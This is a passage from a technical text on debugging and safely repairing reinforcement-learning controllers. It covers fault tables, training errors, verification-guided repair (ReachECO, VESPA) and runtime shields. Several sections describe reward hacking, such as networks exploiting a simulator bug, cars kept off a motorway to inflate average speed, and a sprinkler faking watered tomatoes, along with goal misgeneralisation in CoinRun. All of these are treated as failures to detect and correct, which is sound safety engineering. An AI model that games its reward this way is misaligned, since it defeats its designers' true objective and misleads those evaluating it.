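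A simulation tests the explanation only in the states it visits. For a small network, engineers can state the explanation as a property, such as "within 10 m of the chief, the controller brakes whenever the closing speed exceeds 0.2 m/s", and use a network verifier to check it in every state the property covers.

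## Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose a docking run ends with the deputy breaking the speed limit 5 m from the chief. The cause could be the network, which chose the thrust. It could also be a speed reading that is too low, a simulator that applies each thrust twice, a reward that makes speeding worthwhile, or a training program that mishandles crashes. In these last four cases, the network may be doing what its inputs and training led it to do.

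The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) advises engineers to rule out faults in the simulator, the reward and the recorded data before they change the training algorithm. This is practical advice, not an experimental result, but it makes sense because a simulator check takes minutes and retraining can take days. A sensible order is to reproduce the run, check the specification and the simulator, check the observations and action scaling, compare the reward with the true objective, examine the training, and finally examine the network.

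| Cause | Typical symptom | Test that separates it from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator fault | physically impossible behavior | replay the actions from a script, without the network |
| Wrong scaling of inputs or actions | works in the training software, fails in the flight software | pass one state through both and compare the numbers |
| Sensor drift | performance declines in operation | compare with an independent instrument |
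| Changed operating conditions | performance declines, but the readings are correct | simulate the old conditions and see if performance recovers |
| Reward hacking | high reward, poor results | score the same runs by the true objective |
| Wrong handling of episode ends | wrong predictions of future reward near the end of a run | calculate one training target by hand for each kind of ending |
| Missing exploration | reward stays low from the start | check that a scripted controller succeeds and that the training data contain no successes |
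| Goal misgeneralisation | skilful behavior that leads to the wrong place | separate the goal from whatever accompanied it in training |

### Published lists of faults

Two research groups have collected real faults from programmers' requests for help. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) draws 27 faults from 761 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issue reports and sorts them into 11 types, including missing exploration, failure to detect the end of an episode, and failure to reset the simulator afterwards. Of the 19 practitioners who answered the paper's survey, 89 percent had encountered missing exploration, and 63 percent rated it both serious and hard to fix.

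These faults mostly affect people who write a training algorithm themselves. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) covers people who use ready-made algorithms. Its 48 fault types, derived from 2,787 posts and other records, include an unsuitable discount factor, missing scaling of observations or actions, and training that always starts from the same state.

Both lists cover what programmers ask about in public, which may differ from what goes wrong in deployed controllers. For example, programmers are unlikely to post a short code sample to ask about a thermometer that has drifted over two years. Rachum and colleagues point out that faults in real systems also include errors in data processing and mismatches between the software versions used for training and operation.

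### Reproducing the run and checking the simulator

To reproduce a run, engineers need its starting state, disturbances and random seeds. They can also feed the recorded observations to the frozen network one at a time. If its actions differ from the recorded ones by more than rounding error, the fault is in the surrounding software, which may, for example, have loaded the wrong weights. If the actions match but the real craft moved differently from the simulated one, the simulator or the hardware is at fault.

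Engineers should also check whether a reported violation is real. The ACAS Xu property that failed for 35 networks turned out to be a poor requirement, so repairing the networks would have been wasted effort.

Bista recommends testing a simulator with simple scripted controllers, including one that does nothing and one known to be bad. In the docking task, one second of full thrust from rest should give the 12 kg deputy a speed of 0.083 m/s. A result of 0.167 m/s would mean the simulator applies the thrust twice per step.

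Training can expose simulator faults before people notice them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained networks to fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, rewarding them for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some of the networks earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

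### Observations, actions and changed conditions

In spacecraft docking, a position can be 100 m while a typical speed is 0.2 m/s, so a training program usually rescales both to similar ranges. Suppose it divides positions by 150 and the flight software does not. At 100 m, the network then receives 100 instead of 0.67, and 100 is far outside the range it was trained on. Swapped inputs cause similar trouble, for instance after a programmer reorders the variables. Engineers can find either error by passing the same physical state through both programs and comparing the network's inputs and the force commands sent to the thruster.

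The recorded action may also differ from the executed one. If a safety filter reduces a command of 1 newton to 0.2 newtons but the training data contain the original command, the controller is trained as if a 1-newton push had produced the result of a 0.2-newton push. Bista advises recording both actions and measuring the size of the correction relative to the command, which is 80 percent in this example. If corrections this large are still common after training, the filter is determining much of the system's behavior.

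A sensor can drift without any change in the software. If the deputy's speed sensor reads 0.02 m/s too low, the position readings change by 2 m more over 100 seconds than the speed readings imply, so comparing the two reveals the error. A constant position error of 0.5 m does not create this mismatch, so detecting it requires another instrument, such as a laser rangefinder.

Changed operating conditions can look like drift. Rachum and colleagues describe a cooling controller for a data centre whose temperature sensor reads 5°C too high, and another that was trained on summer weather and has to work in winter. In both cases the readings differ from those in training. Bista's program for detecting such differences calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, for each input and gives a warning above 0.10. For two normal distributions with the same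 standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\delta$, the divergence is

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the temperature normally varies with a standard deviation of 5°C, a sensor error of 5°C gives a value of 0.5 and triggers the warning. A real 5°C change in the weather does the same, so engineers need a second thermometer to tell the two apart. If the second thermometer confirms the readings, they can run the controller in simulated summer weather to see whether it works again.

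The program checks each input separately, so it can miss combinations that were absent from training. For example, the deputy may often have been 5 m away in training, and often have moved at 0.3 m/s, but never both at once.

### Reward hacking

Engineers can recognise reward hacking most easily by scoring the same runs twice, once with the training reward (the proxy) and once with a measure of what they want. Pan and colleagues did this for nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. In one task, self-driving cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true objective is a short average journey time, but the proxy rewards high average speed.

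Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 m/s and another car wants to join them. If it joins, all 21 slow down to 28 m/s. If it stops on the slip road permanently, the average speed is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6 m/s, so the proxy, average speed, is higher when the car never joins. In the experiment, small networks let the cars join, while larger ones learned to stop them.

Performance on the true objective fell for five of the nine rewards. In four of those cases, behavior changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. A reward that works with a small network may therefore fail when engineers switch to a larger one.

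Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of faulty reward, all of which could occur in docking. A reward can give the right quantities the wrong weights, as when the speeding penalty is too small to make the deputy brake. It can measure the wrong quantity, such as average closing speed instead of safe arrival. Or it can cover too little, for example by penalising speeding only within 20 m of the chief.

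Sometimes the proxy depends on a reading that the controller can influence. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a toy task in which an agent has to water tomatoes but can also reach a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. To catch this, engineers have to measure the true state in a way the controller cannot affect.

A simpler check is to measure the correlation between the reward and the true objective over many runs. A low correlation is a warning, but a high one doesn't rule out reward hacking, which occurred in most of Pan and colleagues' cases despite a strong positive correlation. Checking whether the runs with the highest reward also do well on the true objective is more informative.

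### Faults in training

At each step, many training algorithms compare the predicted future reward with a target, which consists of the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state:

$$y=r+\gamma\,(1-d)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the predicted future reward from the next state $s'$, and $d$ is 1 if the run has truly ended and 0 otherwise. Leaving out $d$ can make a crash look rewarding. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −1, the simulator resets the deputy to a new starting state with a predicted value of 2, and $\gamma=0.99$. The target should be −1, but without $d$ it is −1 + 0.99 × 2 = 0.98.

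The opposite mistake is to set $d=1$ when a run stops only because the simulator reached its time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this as a common error in tasks that have no natural time limit. Suppose a controller balances a pole and earns 1 point per step, which adds up to almost 100 discounted points when $\gamma=0.99$. If the program treats the time limit as a true end, the target for the last step is 1 instead of almost 100, even though the pole is still balanced. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that handling time limits correctly increased the total reward of a simulated walking robot by about 10 to 20 percent.

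Bista's automatic check requires the target at the end of an episode to equal the last reward. It catches a missing termination flag $d$, but it passes a program that treats time limits as true ends. Engineers should therefore test a crash and a time-out separately.

The discount factor can cause a fault with a single wrong number. One of the faults that Rachum and colleagues propose is a factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 in a small grid world where an agent looks for treasure. A large treasure is worth 10 points and a small one 1 point. Suppose the agent can collect each only once and has to choose which to go for, and the large one is $k$ steps farther away. The large one has the higher discounted value if

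$$10\,\gamma^{k}>1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k<\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

The limit is 229.1 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 1.9 for $\gamma=0.3$, so the large treasure is worth up to 229 extra steps in the first case and only one in the second. The agent with the wrong discount factor walks to the nearest small treasure, and an observer might conclude that it cannot see the large one.

Moving the large treasure reveals the cause. With a factor of 0.3, the agent should choose the large treasure when it is one step farther away than the small one, but not when it is two steps farther. If the training program instead caps every reward at 1, a common technique called reward clipping, the agent has no reason to take even one extra step for the large treasure. An agent that cannot see the large treasure would not choose it even when it is closer.

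A third planted fault reduces the large treasure from 10 points to 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent should still prefer it even if reaching it takes 40 extra steps, and no trip across the 6 × 6 grid needs more than 10. The fault would therefore not change the choice between two treasures that the agent can collect once. It matters if the agent can collect small treasures repeatedly, because together they can be worth far more than 1.5 points.

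Long tasks are especially sensitive to the discount factor $\gamma$. At the start of a docking run of 450 decisions, a reward for success at the end is worth about 1 percent of its full value when $\gamma=0.99$ and 64 percent when $\gamma=0.999$.

If the reward never rises, the agent may never have reached the goal during training. Bista suggests checking whether random actions ever earn a positive reward and whether a scripted expert can complete the task. If the expert succeeds but random actions never earn a reward, the likely problem is exploration. If the expert fails too, the fault is more likely to be in the simulator or the task definition than in the training algorithm.

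Two training runs can differ by chance, so retraining once without a suspected fault does not prove that the fault caused the failure. Thomas and colleagues insert faults on purpose to assess test methods. For each fault, they train ten pairs of controllers, one with the fault and one without it, using the same random seed within each pair. They then use a statistical test to compare how often the two groups fail. Engineers can use the same procedure to confirm a diagnosis.

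### A capable controller with the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct and training succeeds, but the controller pursues a different goal once conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end.

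The reward record distinguishes this fault from reward hacking. A controller that hacks its reward earns high reward while doing the wrong thing. The CoinRun agent earned nothing when it missed the coin, so its behavior was wrong even by the reward it had trained on. The agent was also skillful, unlike one that cannot cope with new levels and gets stuck or dies.

Engineers can find out which feature a controller follows by separating features that always occurred together in training. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so it was mostly following colour rather than shape. The docking controller has few features to confuse in this way, because its four inputs are measured relative to the chief. A camera-based controller trained only with the docking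 port in sunlight might learn to fly towards the brightest object. Engineers could test for this by putting the port in shadow and a bright panel next to it.

Varying the training conditions helps if it separates the goal from features that usually appear with it. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But such rare levels, like rare crashes, may have too little effect on training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that the fault persisted in grid worlds when training used randomly varied levels. Methods that focused on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result were more robust, though not perfect. Randomising a satellite's moments of inertia, as the InnoCube team did, does not test for this fault because it does not vary the goal.

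### Evidence that tools and explanations help

If none of these checks finds the cause, engineers can examine the network with methods such as saliency maps or counterfactual states. A few experiments have measured whether these methods help people diagnose failures correctly.

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2021) showed people without machine-learning expertise videos of two agents playing Space Invaders. One agent could not see its own ship. Participants had to pick out the faulty agent and say which of four kinds of object it could not see. They then looked at 20 game images, each next to an altered image in which the agent would have acted differently, and answered again.

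Of the 30 people who saw altered images produced by a neural network, 17 (57 percent) picked the faulty agent before seeing them and 27 (90 percent) did afterwards. None named the missing object before, and 60 percent did afterwards. Another 30 people followed the same procedure with the most similar real game images, and their success rate fell from 63 to 47 percent. That fall could be due to chance, but the comparison suggests that the content of the explanation mattered, not just the extra time and second attempt. It also suggests that a poor explanation may be no better than none.

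The task was also easier than real debugging because participants knew that one agent was faulty, had a fault-free one to compare it with, and chose the fault from a list of four.

Programmers may benefit more from a tool that monitors training. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that checks for symptoms such as repeated actions, sudden changes in the network's output or too little exploration, and suggests likely causes. On 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, it correctly diagnosed 10 of 12 faults, missing a wrong calculation of the discounted reward and a missing activation function.

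In a second test, 15 developers looked for five planted faults in a short cart-pole program. In 15 minutes without the tool, they diagnosed 0.87 faults on average, and six diagnosed none. In another 10 minutes with the tool, they diagnosed an average of 3.13. The difference probably overstates the tool's benefit, because everyone worked on the same program both times, first without the tool. Bouchoucha and colleagues had also marked where the faults were, but without the tool, developers often could not say what was wrong with the marked lines.

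### Scoring explanations by the repairs they lead to

Each of these studies tested one or two kinds of help. In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed EvalXRL, a benchmark that would compare many explanation methods on the same faults. An AI coding agent would try to repair a faulty controller using the controller's source code and one explanation method, which it could use as often as its budget allowed. The planted faults include the wrong discount factor, the drifting temperature sensor and the cooling controller trained for the wrong season.

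The score depends on how well the repaired controller performs:

$$\text{score}=\frac{P_{\text{repaired}}-P_{\text{faulty}}}{P_{\text{healthy}}-P_{\text{faulty}}}$$

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. If the faulty controller scores 40 points, a healthy one 100 and the repaired one 85, the repair score is 0.75. The same coding agent also attempts the repair without any explanation method. If that repair scores 0.70, only 0.05 of the 0.75 is credited to the method. In another comparison, the agent receives a plain description of the fault, to show how much of the difficulty lies in the repair itself.

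Rachum and colleagues predict that no single method will be best for all faults, and that some methods will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. They have published only the design and leave the first trial to a later paper. They also cite ALMANACS, an earlier test of explanations for language models, in which none of the methods did better than giving no explanation.

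Full access to the source code may make some of the planted faults too easy to find. A coding agent can spot a discount factor of 0.3 by reading the settings, without any explanation of the controller's behavior. The cooling controller trained on summer weather is a better test because its code contains no error.

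## Repairing a controller or guarding it in operation

When a verifier shows that a controller is unsafe or cannot prove it safe, engineers can either change the controller or keep it and add a guard that overrides unsafe actions in operation. Either way, they have to identify which action to change, and it often comes earlier than the last action before the failure.

### Why changing the last action can be too late

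*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* demonstrates this with its own simplified model of cruise control. The state consists of the gap $p$ to the car ahead, in metres, and the relative velocity $v$, which is negative while the gap is closing. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller picks a relative acceleration $a$ between −100 and 100 m/s², where positive values mean braking. The next state is

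$$p' = p + 0.1\,v + 0.005\,a,\qquad v' = v + 0.1\,a$$

The car ahead keeps a constant speed, and a crash occurs when $p$ reaches zero. The brakes are about ten times stronger than those of an ordinary car, so the distances below are unrealistically short.

Under full braking from a closing speed of $v$ m/s, the gap shrinks by $v^2/200$ metres before it stops closing, which is 18 m at 60 m/s. If the controller never brakes at that speed, the gap at successive decisions is 23, 17, 11 and 5 m, and then the car crashes. A guard that checks only one decision ahead would not intervene until the gap is 5 m. By then full braking is too late to prevent the crash, because the car still covers 5.5 m in the next tenth of a second. The last chance to avoid the crash was three decisions earlier, at 23 m.

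The states at 17, 11 and 5 m belong to the losing set, the states from which the car will crash whatever the controller does. In this model, the losing set has a simple formula, $p\le v^2/200$ when the gap is closing. Most systems have no known formula for it, and computing the set exactly can be infeasible.

### Fine-tuning on counterexamples

Retraining on counterexamples may never finish, because each round can introduce new failures. Starting training at the moment of failure also helps little if the controller can no longer recover, so *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier states.

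The controllers are decision trees. The verifier records the action the tree takes in each piece of the reachable set. When a piece violates the requirement, the program uses the recorded actions to trace it back to earlier states, going back 10 steps in a cart-pole task and up to 200 in MountainCar. Half of the new training runs start in these earlier states, and the other half start normally so that the tree does not get worse at the rest of the task. The program then verifies the new tree and discards it if the result is worse than before.

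In MountainCar, the car had to reach its goal within 200 steps. For the 12 original trees, the verifier could prove this for 56 percent of the starting region on average. After at most five rounds of fine-tuning, 53 of 60 attempts produced a tree that provably reaches the goal from the whole region. The same procedure without the counterexamples succeeded in 46 attempts, so most of the benefit came from repeated training and verification.

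On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 without the counterexamples. No tree was proved safe for the required 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average reward fell from 496 to 423, out of a maximum of 500. König and colleagues suggest this happened because the fine-tuning runs ended at step 200, while the reward was measured over 500 steps.

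They also found a cart-pole tree that earned nearly the maximum reward and failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A verifier can identify such states, which ordinary training would almost never visit.

### Correcting a network with its own rules

A network may have learned the right decision in one situation but not in its mirror image. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, LEGIBLE, that uses this to correct a network without retraining it. LEGIBLE records 600 runs and extracts rules describing which actions the network takes or avoids. In Pac-Man, one rule is to avoid going north if there is no food to the north and a wall blocks the way.

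An engineer then specifies symmetries of the task, such as rotation by 90 degrees, and the program converts the rule into versions for east, south and west. The program runs the network with these rules enforced. A rule can either prescribe an action, which replaces the network's choice, or forbid one. If the average reward rises significantly, the network had not learned the general rule. Finally, the program combines the useful sets of rules, adding each set only if the reward rises further.

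The docking task has a symmetry of this kind. Its equations still hold if every position, velocity and thrust changes sign, so a good rule for braking on one side of the chief is also good on the opposite side. Swapping $x$ and $y$ is not valid because the orbital terms differ.

Tappler and colleagues tested five networks on each of 11 tasks. In the largest Pac-Man level, the rules raised the average reward from 1,591 to 2,014, whereas doubling the training gave 1,552. In a fast motorway task, the rules raised it from 48 to 194, and doubling the training raised it to 74. At an intersection, the rules raised it only from 11.5 to 12.7. Randomly generated rules exposed more weaknesses than the symmetries did in three of the five driving tasks, so the chosen symmetries may not have suited those tasks well.

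LEGIBLE keeps rules that improve average reward in simulation, which is weak evidence about rare crashes. It can therefore improve performance and find gaps in what a network has learned, but any safety proof has to come from another method.

### ReachECO step by step

ReachECO, the repair method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, uses the verifier to find the action that has to change. It works on controllers that output one fixed action in each cell of the state space.

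1. **Forward reachability.** The program computes boxes that contain every state the closed loop can reach, step by step, and splits them at cell boundaries.
2. **Failing boxes.** A box fails if its action could lead to an unsafe state during the next step, or to a state already known to be losing.
3. **Backtracking.** The program tries other actions in the failing box. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for two steps, then goes back another and requires three, and so on. Every box that an action could lead to needs a safe action of its own.
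4. **Joint solution.** Each successful search produces a constraint on the actions in certain cells. A solver chooses one action per cell so that all constraints hold, and prefers actions close to the original ones. If two constraints demand different actions in the same cell, the program goes further back to look for another solution.
5. **Renewed verification.** The program repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

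The procedure ends when no box fails within the time horizon. It can end earlier, with a proof that holds for unlimited time, if the next step reaches no states outside the current boxes.

In the cruise control example, we can treat each box as a single state. The first failure occurs at a gap of 5 m, where no action prevents the crash. The program goes back to 11 m, where full braking leaves gaps of 5.5 and then 1 m. Braking is safe for the required two steps, so the program accepts it and resumes verification, which fails on the next step. The search then goes back to 17 m, where braking delays the crash until the fifth step. After that failure, it goes back to 23 m, where six steps of full braking stop the gap from closing, with 5 m left.

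If the program already has the losing set, it can skip much of this work. It would immediately rule out coasting from 23 m, which leads to a losing state at 17 m, and would brake. ReachECO can also find losing states as it runs. If every available action from a box leads only to losing states, the box is losing too, and later searches can stop there.

Any controller that ReachECO returns as repaired is provably safe in the model. The procedure always terminates. It finds a repair if one exists among the actions it tries, its over-approximations are tight enough to prove the result, and the solver doesn't run out of time. Otherwise it returns "unknown". The patch is a small circuit that adds a correction in the repaired cells and leaves every other cell unchanged.

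### Repair times and other methods

The cruise control tests used five controllers, which crashed in 12 to 33 percent of simulated runs before repair. The set of starting states included gaps of up to 30 m between cars and covered about 96 percent of the states from which a closing car can still avoid a crash.

| Knowledge of the losing set | Average time for verification and repair |
|---|---|
| none | 163 s |
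| learned during repair | 29 s |
| partial set computed beforehand | 11 s |
| exact set | 3 s |

Without knowledge of the losing set, the time varied by about 100 seconds between controllers, so the ratios are approximate. For gaps of up to 100 m, trying 11 actions at each step became infeasible without the exact losing set. ReachECO still repaired the controllers in 19 seconds on average when the only alternative it tried was full braking, but this shortcut requires an engineer to know which action is safe.

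After repair, none of the controllers crashed, and their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The reward deducts 2,000 points for a crash and is otherwise higher for gentle driving, so avoiding crashes increases it. In a task where unsafe shortcuts increase the reward, a repair could lower it.

The next table compares ReachECO with other methods for gaps of up to 100 m. "Changed" is the share of states in which the controller's output differs from the original.

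| Method | Given information | Time | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | exact losing set | 2 s | 8% | proved safe |
| Retraining, table-based controllers | exact losing set | 25 s | 97% | proved safe |
| Retraining, ReLU networks | exact losing set | 1,760 s | 48% | proved safe |
| REASSURE, one ReLU network | exact losing set | 88 s | 1% | no proof |
| ReachECO, full braking only | definition of a crash | 19 s | 13% | proved safe |
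| STLGym, ReLU networks | definition of a crash | 47 s | 41% | still crashed |

The two retraining methods teach the controller to brake fully in the states where the verifier found failures. REASSURE instead attaches a small patch network for each faulty region. It changed the fewest outputs, partly because the ReLU network it repaired was safer to begin with. However, the verifier could not handle the patched network's structure.

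STLGym is a fine-tuning method that rewards the controller for maximizing the smallest gap in a run. The researchers fine-tuned five networks and tested ten versions of each, taken during fine-tuning. All 50 versions crashed from some starting states near the edge of the losing set. In some training runs, the reward fell sharply.

### Repairs in docking and Car2D

The docking controller that needed 3,309 changed cells broke the speed limit in 24 percent of simulated runs from the verified starting region. Repair and verification together took about 65 minutes. The changed cells are less than 0.001 percent of the total, and most are close to the chief. To find alternatives, the program used a simple rule of flying towards the docking point at 0.15 m/s. The reward rose from 3.00 to 3.06.

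Reachability analysis kept this patch small. A simpler approach would change every cell from which the deputy could break the limit within one step, even cells it never visits. By a conservative estimate, this would have required about 120,000 extra lookup tables, compared with 6,400 for ReachECO's patch.

In the Car2D task, a car has to steer around two obstacles. The verifier could not certify the controller that had completed 1,000 runs without failing, because it found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 cells, and after 42 seconds the controller passed verification. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells. The original actions there may have been rare but real faults, or they may have looked unsafe only because of the over-approximation. In the second case, the repair changed an already safe controller so that the verifier could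 prove it safe.

These three tasks each have two to four state variables. ReachECO needs a controller with a fixed action in each cell, so it cannot repair an ordinary ReLU or tanh network. With more state variables, both verification and the search for alternative actions would take more computation, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* names this as the main challenge for future work.

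### Shields built from a model

A shield is a program that checks each action before the actuators carry it out. If the network chooses from a list, the shield can remove unsafe options, which is called action masking. If the action is a number such as a thrust, the shield can replace it with the nearest safe value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this projection.

A theorem prover can supply the rule that the shield enforces. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car approaching a stop sign. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

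$$2b\,d\;\ge\;v^2+(A+b)\,(A\epsilon^2+2\epsilon v)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the sign, $v$ the speed, $b$ the braking deceleration, $A$ the acceleration and $\epsilon$ the longest time between decisions. The condition ensures that the car can still stop in time after accelerating for $\epsilon$ seconds.

For example, a car driving at 20 m/s with $b=8$ m/s², $A=3$ m/s² and $\epsilon=0.5$ seconds needs 25 m to stop if it brakes immediately. If it accelerates first, it covers 10.4 m and then needs 28.9 m to stop from its higher speed. The shield therefore allows acceleration only when the sign is at least 39.3 m away. Because this rule includes the whole braking distance, rather than checking only the next state, it intervenes before the car enters the losing set.

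Fulton and colleagues point out that such a shield needs the relevant state and a model of what other road users might do and how actions affect the motion. In a real car, the distance to the stop sign comes from a vision system. If that system misses the sign, the shield will let the car drive past it.

### Barrier-function filters

A filter can also enforce a barrier condition at each step. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, test this on a simulated vehicle that drives to a goal among ten circular obstacles. For each obstacle, they define the safety margin

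$$h=\text{distance to the obstacle}-\frac{m\,v^2}{2F_b}$$

where $m$ is the vehicle's mass, $v$ its speed towards the obstacle and $F_b$ its maximum braking force. The fraction is the braking distance. At each step, the filter finds the action closest to the network's choice that satisfies

$$h_{\text{next}}\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

for every obstacle. In this formula $\gamma$ is a setting of the filter between 0 and 1, not the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.25$, a margin of 0.4 m may shrink to 0.3 m in one step but no further, so the vehicle approaches an obstacle gradually. The filter must know the mass, the braking force and the positions of the obstacles.

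For docking, the margin could be $h=0.2+2nd-v$, the amount by which the deputy is below the speed limit. Suppose the deputy is 5 m from the chief and flying towards it at 0.205 m/s, and the network commands 0.1 newtons of thrust towards the chief. After one second the speed would be 0.213 m/s and the limit 0.210 m/s. With $\gamma=1$, the filter only requires the next margin not to be negative, so it would reduce the thrust to about 0.058 newtons. Looking one step ahead is enough here because a second of full braking slows the deputy by 0.083 m/s, while the limit falls by only about 0.0004 m/s.

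### Switching to a backup controller

A third kind of guard switches to a simple controller that engineers have already verified. InnoCube's Safety Cage and Astrobee's standard controller work this way, with fixed limits as the switching conditions. Xiong and Jagannathan instead derive the condition from reachability analysis. They verify a family of linear controllers for a plant with linear equations and bounded noise. At each step, the guard predicts which states the network's action could lead to and allows the action only if the backup controller is verified from all of them. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

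The verifier does not need to analyse the network, so the method can handle much larger plants. Xiong and Jagannathan report verifying plants with more than 800 dimensions, compared with 12 state variables for the largest plant in the 2026 reachability competition. Their guarantee is probabilistic and covers a fixed number of steps. These results and the vehicle tested by Stolz and colleagues do not fit the description by Marzari and colleagues, who write that shields have so far been shown mainly in small, discrete tasks.

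The backup must be able to keep the plant safe starting from any state in which it may have to take over. If engineers can verify the backup only for a small region of states, the guard has to intervene whenever the network's action would take the plant outside that region, even if the resulting state would be safe.

### What interventions cost

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) measures this loss of performance for a guard with a backup controller. On the easier of two cart-pole tasks, the guarded controller earned the maximum of 200 points and was safe in every run. On the harder one, it was also safe in every run but averaged only 31 points. A method that only penalises violations during training earned 171 points and was safe in 81 percent of runs. Another training method, CPO, earned 152 points and was safe in 98 percent.

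On a simulated hopping robot, the same guard intervened at every step. The robot stayed safe and earned 1,000 points for doing so, but the backup controller chose every action. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a similar case with a pendulum, in which the guard overrode the network on 80.6 percent of steps.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the loss of total reward for its own shield:

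$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,\Delta_r}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\eta$ measures how often the shield intervenes, $\Delta_r$ measures how much worse its replacement actions are, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\Delta_r=1$, interventions on 5 percent of steps lower the total discounted reward by at most 5 points. Interventions on 80 percent of steps could lower it by 80 points, and a controller that earns one point per step has a total of at most 100.

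Researchers disagree about how to reduce interventions. Mitsch proposes adding the safety margin to the reward, so that the network learns to stay within the rules. Fulton and colleagues tried a cruder version in an Atari game, deducting points whenever the guard rejected the network's action. The network performed worse and did not learn to avoid unsafe states. Their test does not rule out Mitsch's proposal, because the fixed penalty only marked an action as rejected, whereas a margin measures how close the network is to a violation.

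### When the guard's model is wrong

Stolz and colleagues tested what happens when the vehicle changes but its filter does not. They trained five networks with a braking force of 2 and a mass of 1, in the simulation's units, then varied the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6. At a speed of 2, the original filter uses a braking distance of 1. If the braking force drops to 0.5, the true distance is 4, so the filter lets the vehicle come much too close to obstacles.

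With the outdated filter, the vehicles collided mainly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. Once the researchers gave the filter the correct values, there were no collisions at any setting in 100 runs per network. The corrected filter intervened more often when the brakes were weak, because it had to allow for a longer braking distance. The vehicles reached their goals more often when the brakes were strong. Fine-tuning or retraining the networks afterwards helped when the engine was stronger than before, but otherwise made little difference.

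Updating a filter in this way is much quicker than repairing a controller, because a patch such as ReachECO's also depends on the plant model and would need a new reachability analysis. However, the update requires knowing the new values. The simulator supplied them in the experiment, but worn brakes give no direct reading of their remaining force. Engineers would have to estimate it from how the vehicle responds, or assume a lower force from the start and accept more interventions.

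A guard can also allow for a fault in advance. If the deputy is coasting towards the chief at 0.205 m/s when its thrusters stop responding for 20 seconds, as InnoCube's wheels did, it travels 4.1 m, which lowers its speed limit by about 0.008 m/s. A filter that assumes working thrusters could let the deputy fly exactly at the limit, and the deputy would then exceed the limit within the first second of the outage. Keeping the speed at least 0.009 m/s below the limit would cover such an outage, as long as the thrusters fail with no thrust. If a thruster stuck at full power, the deputy would use up that margin in about a tenth of a second.
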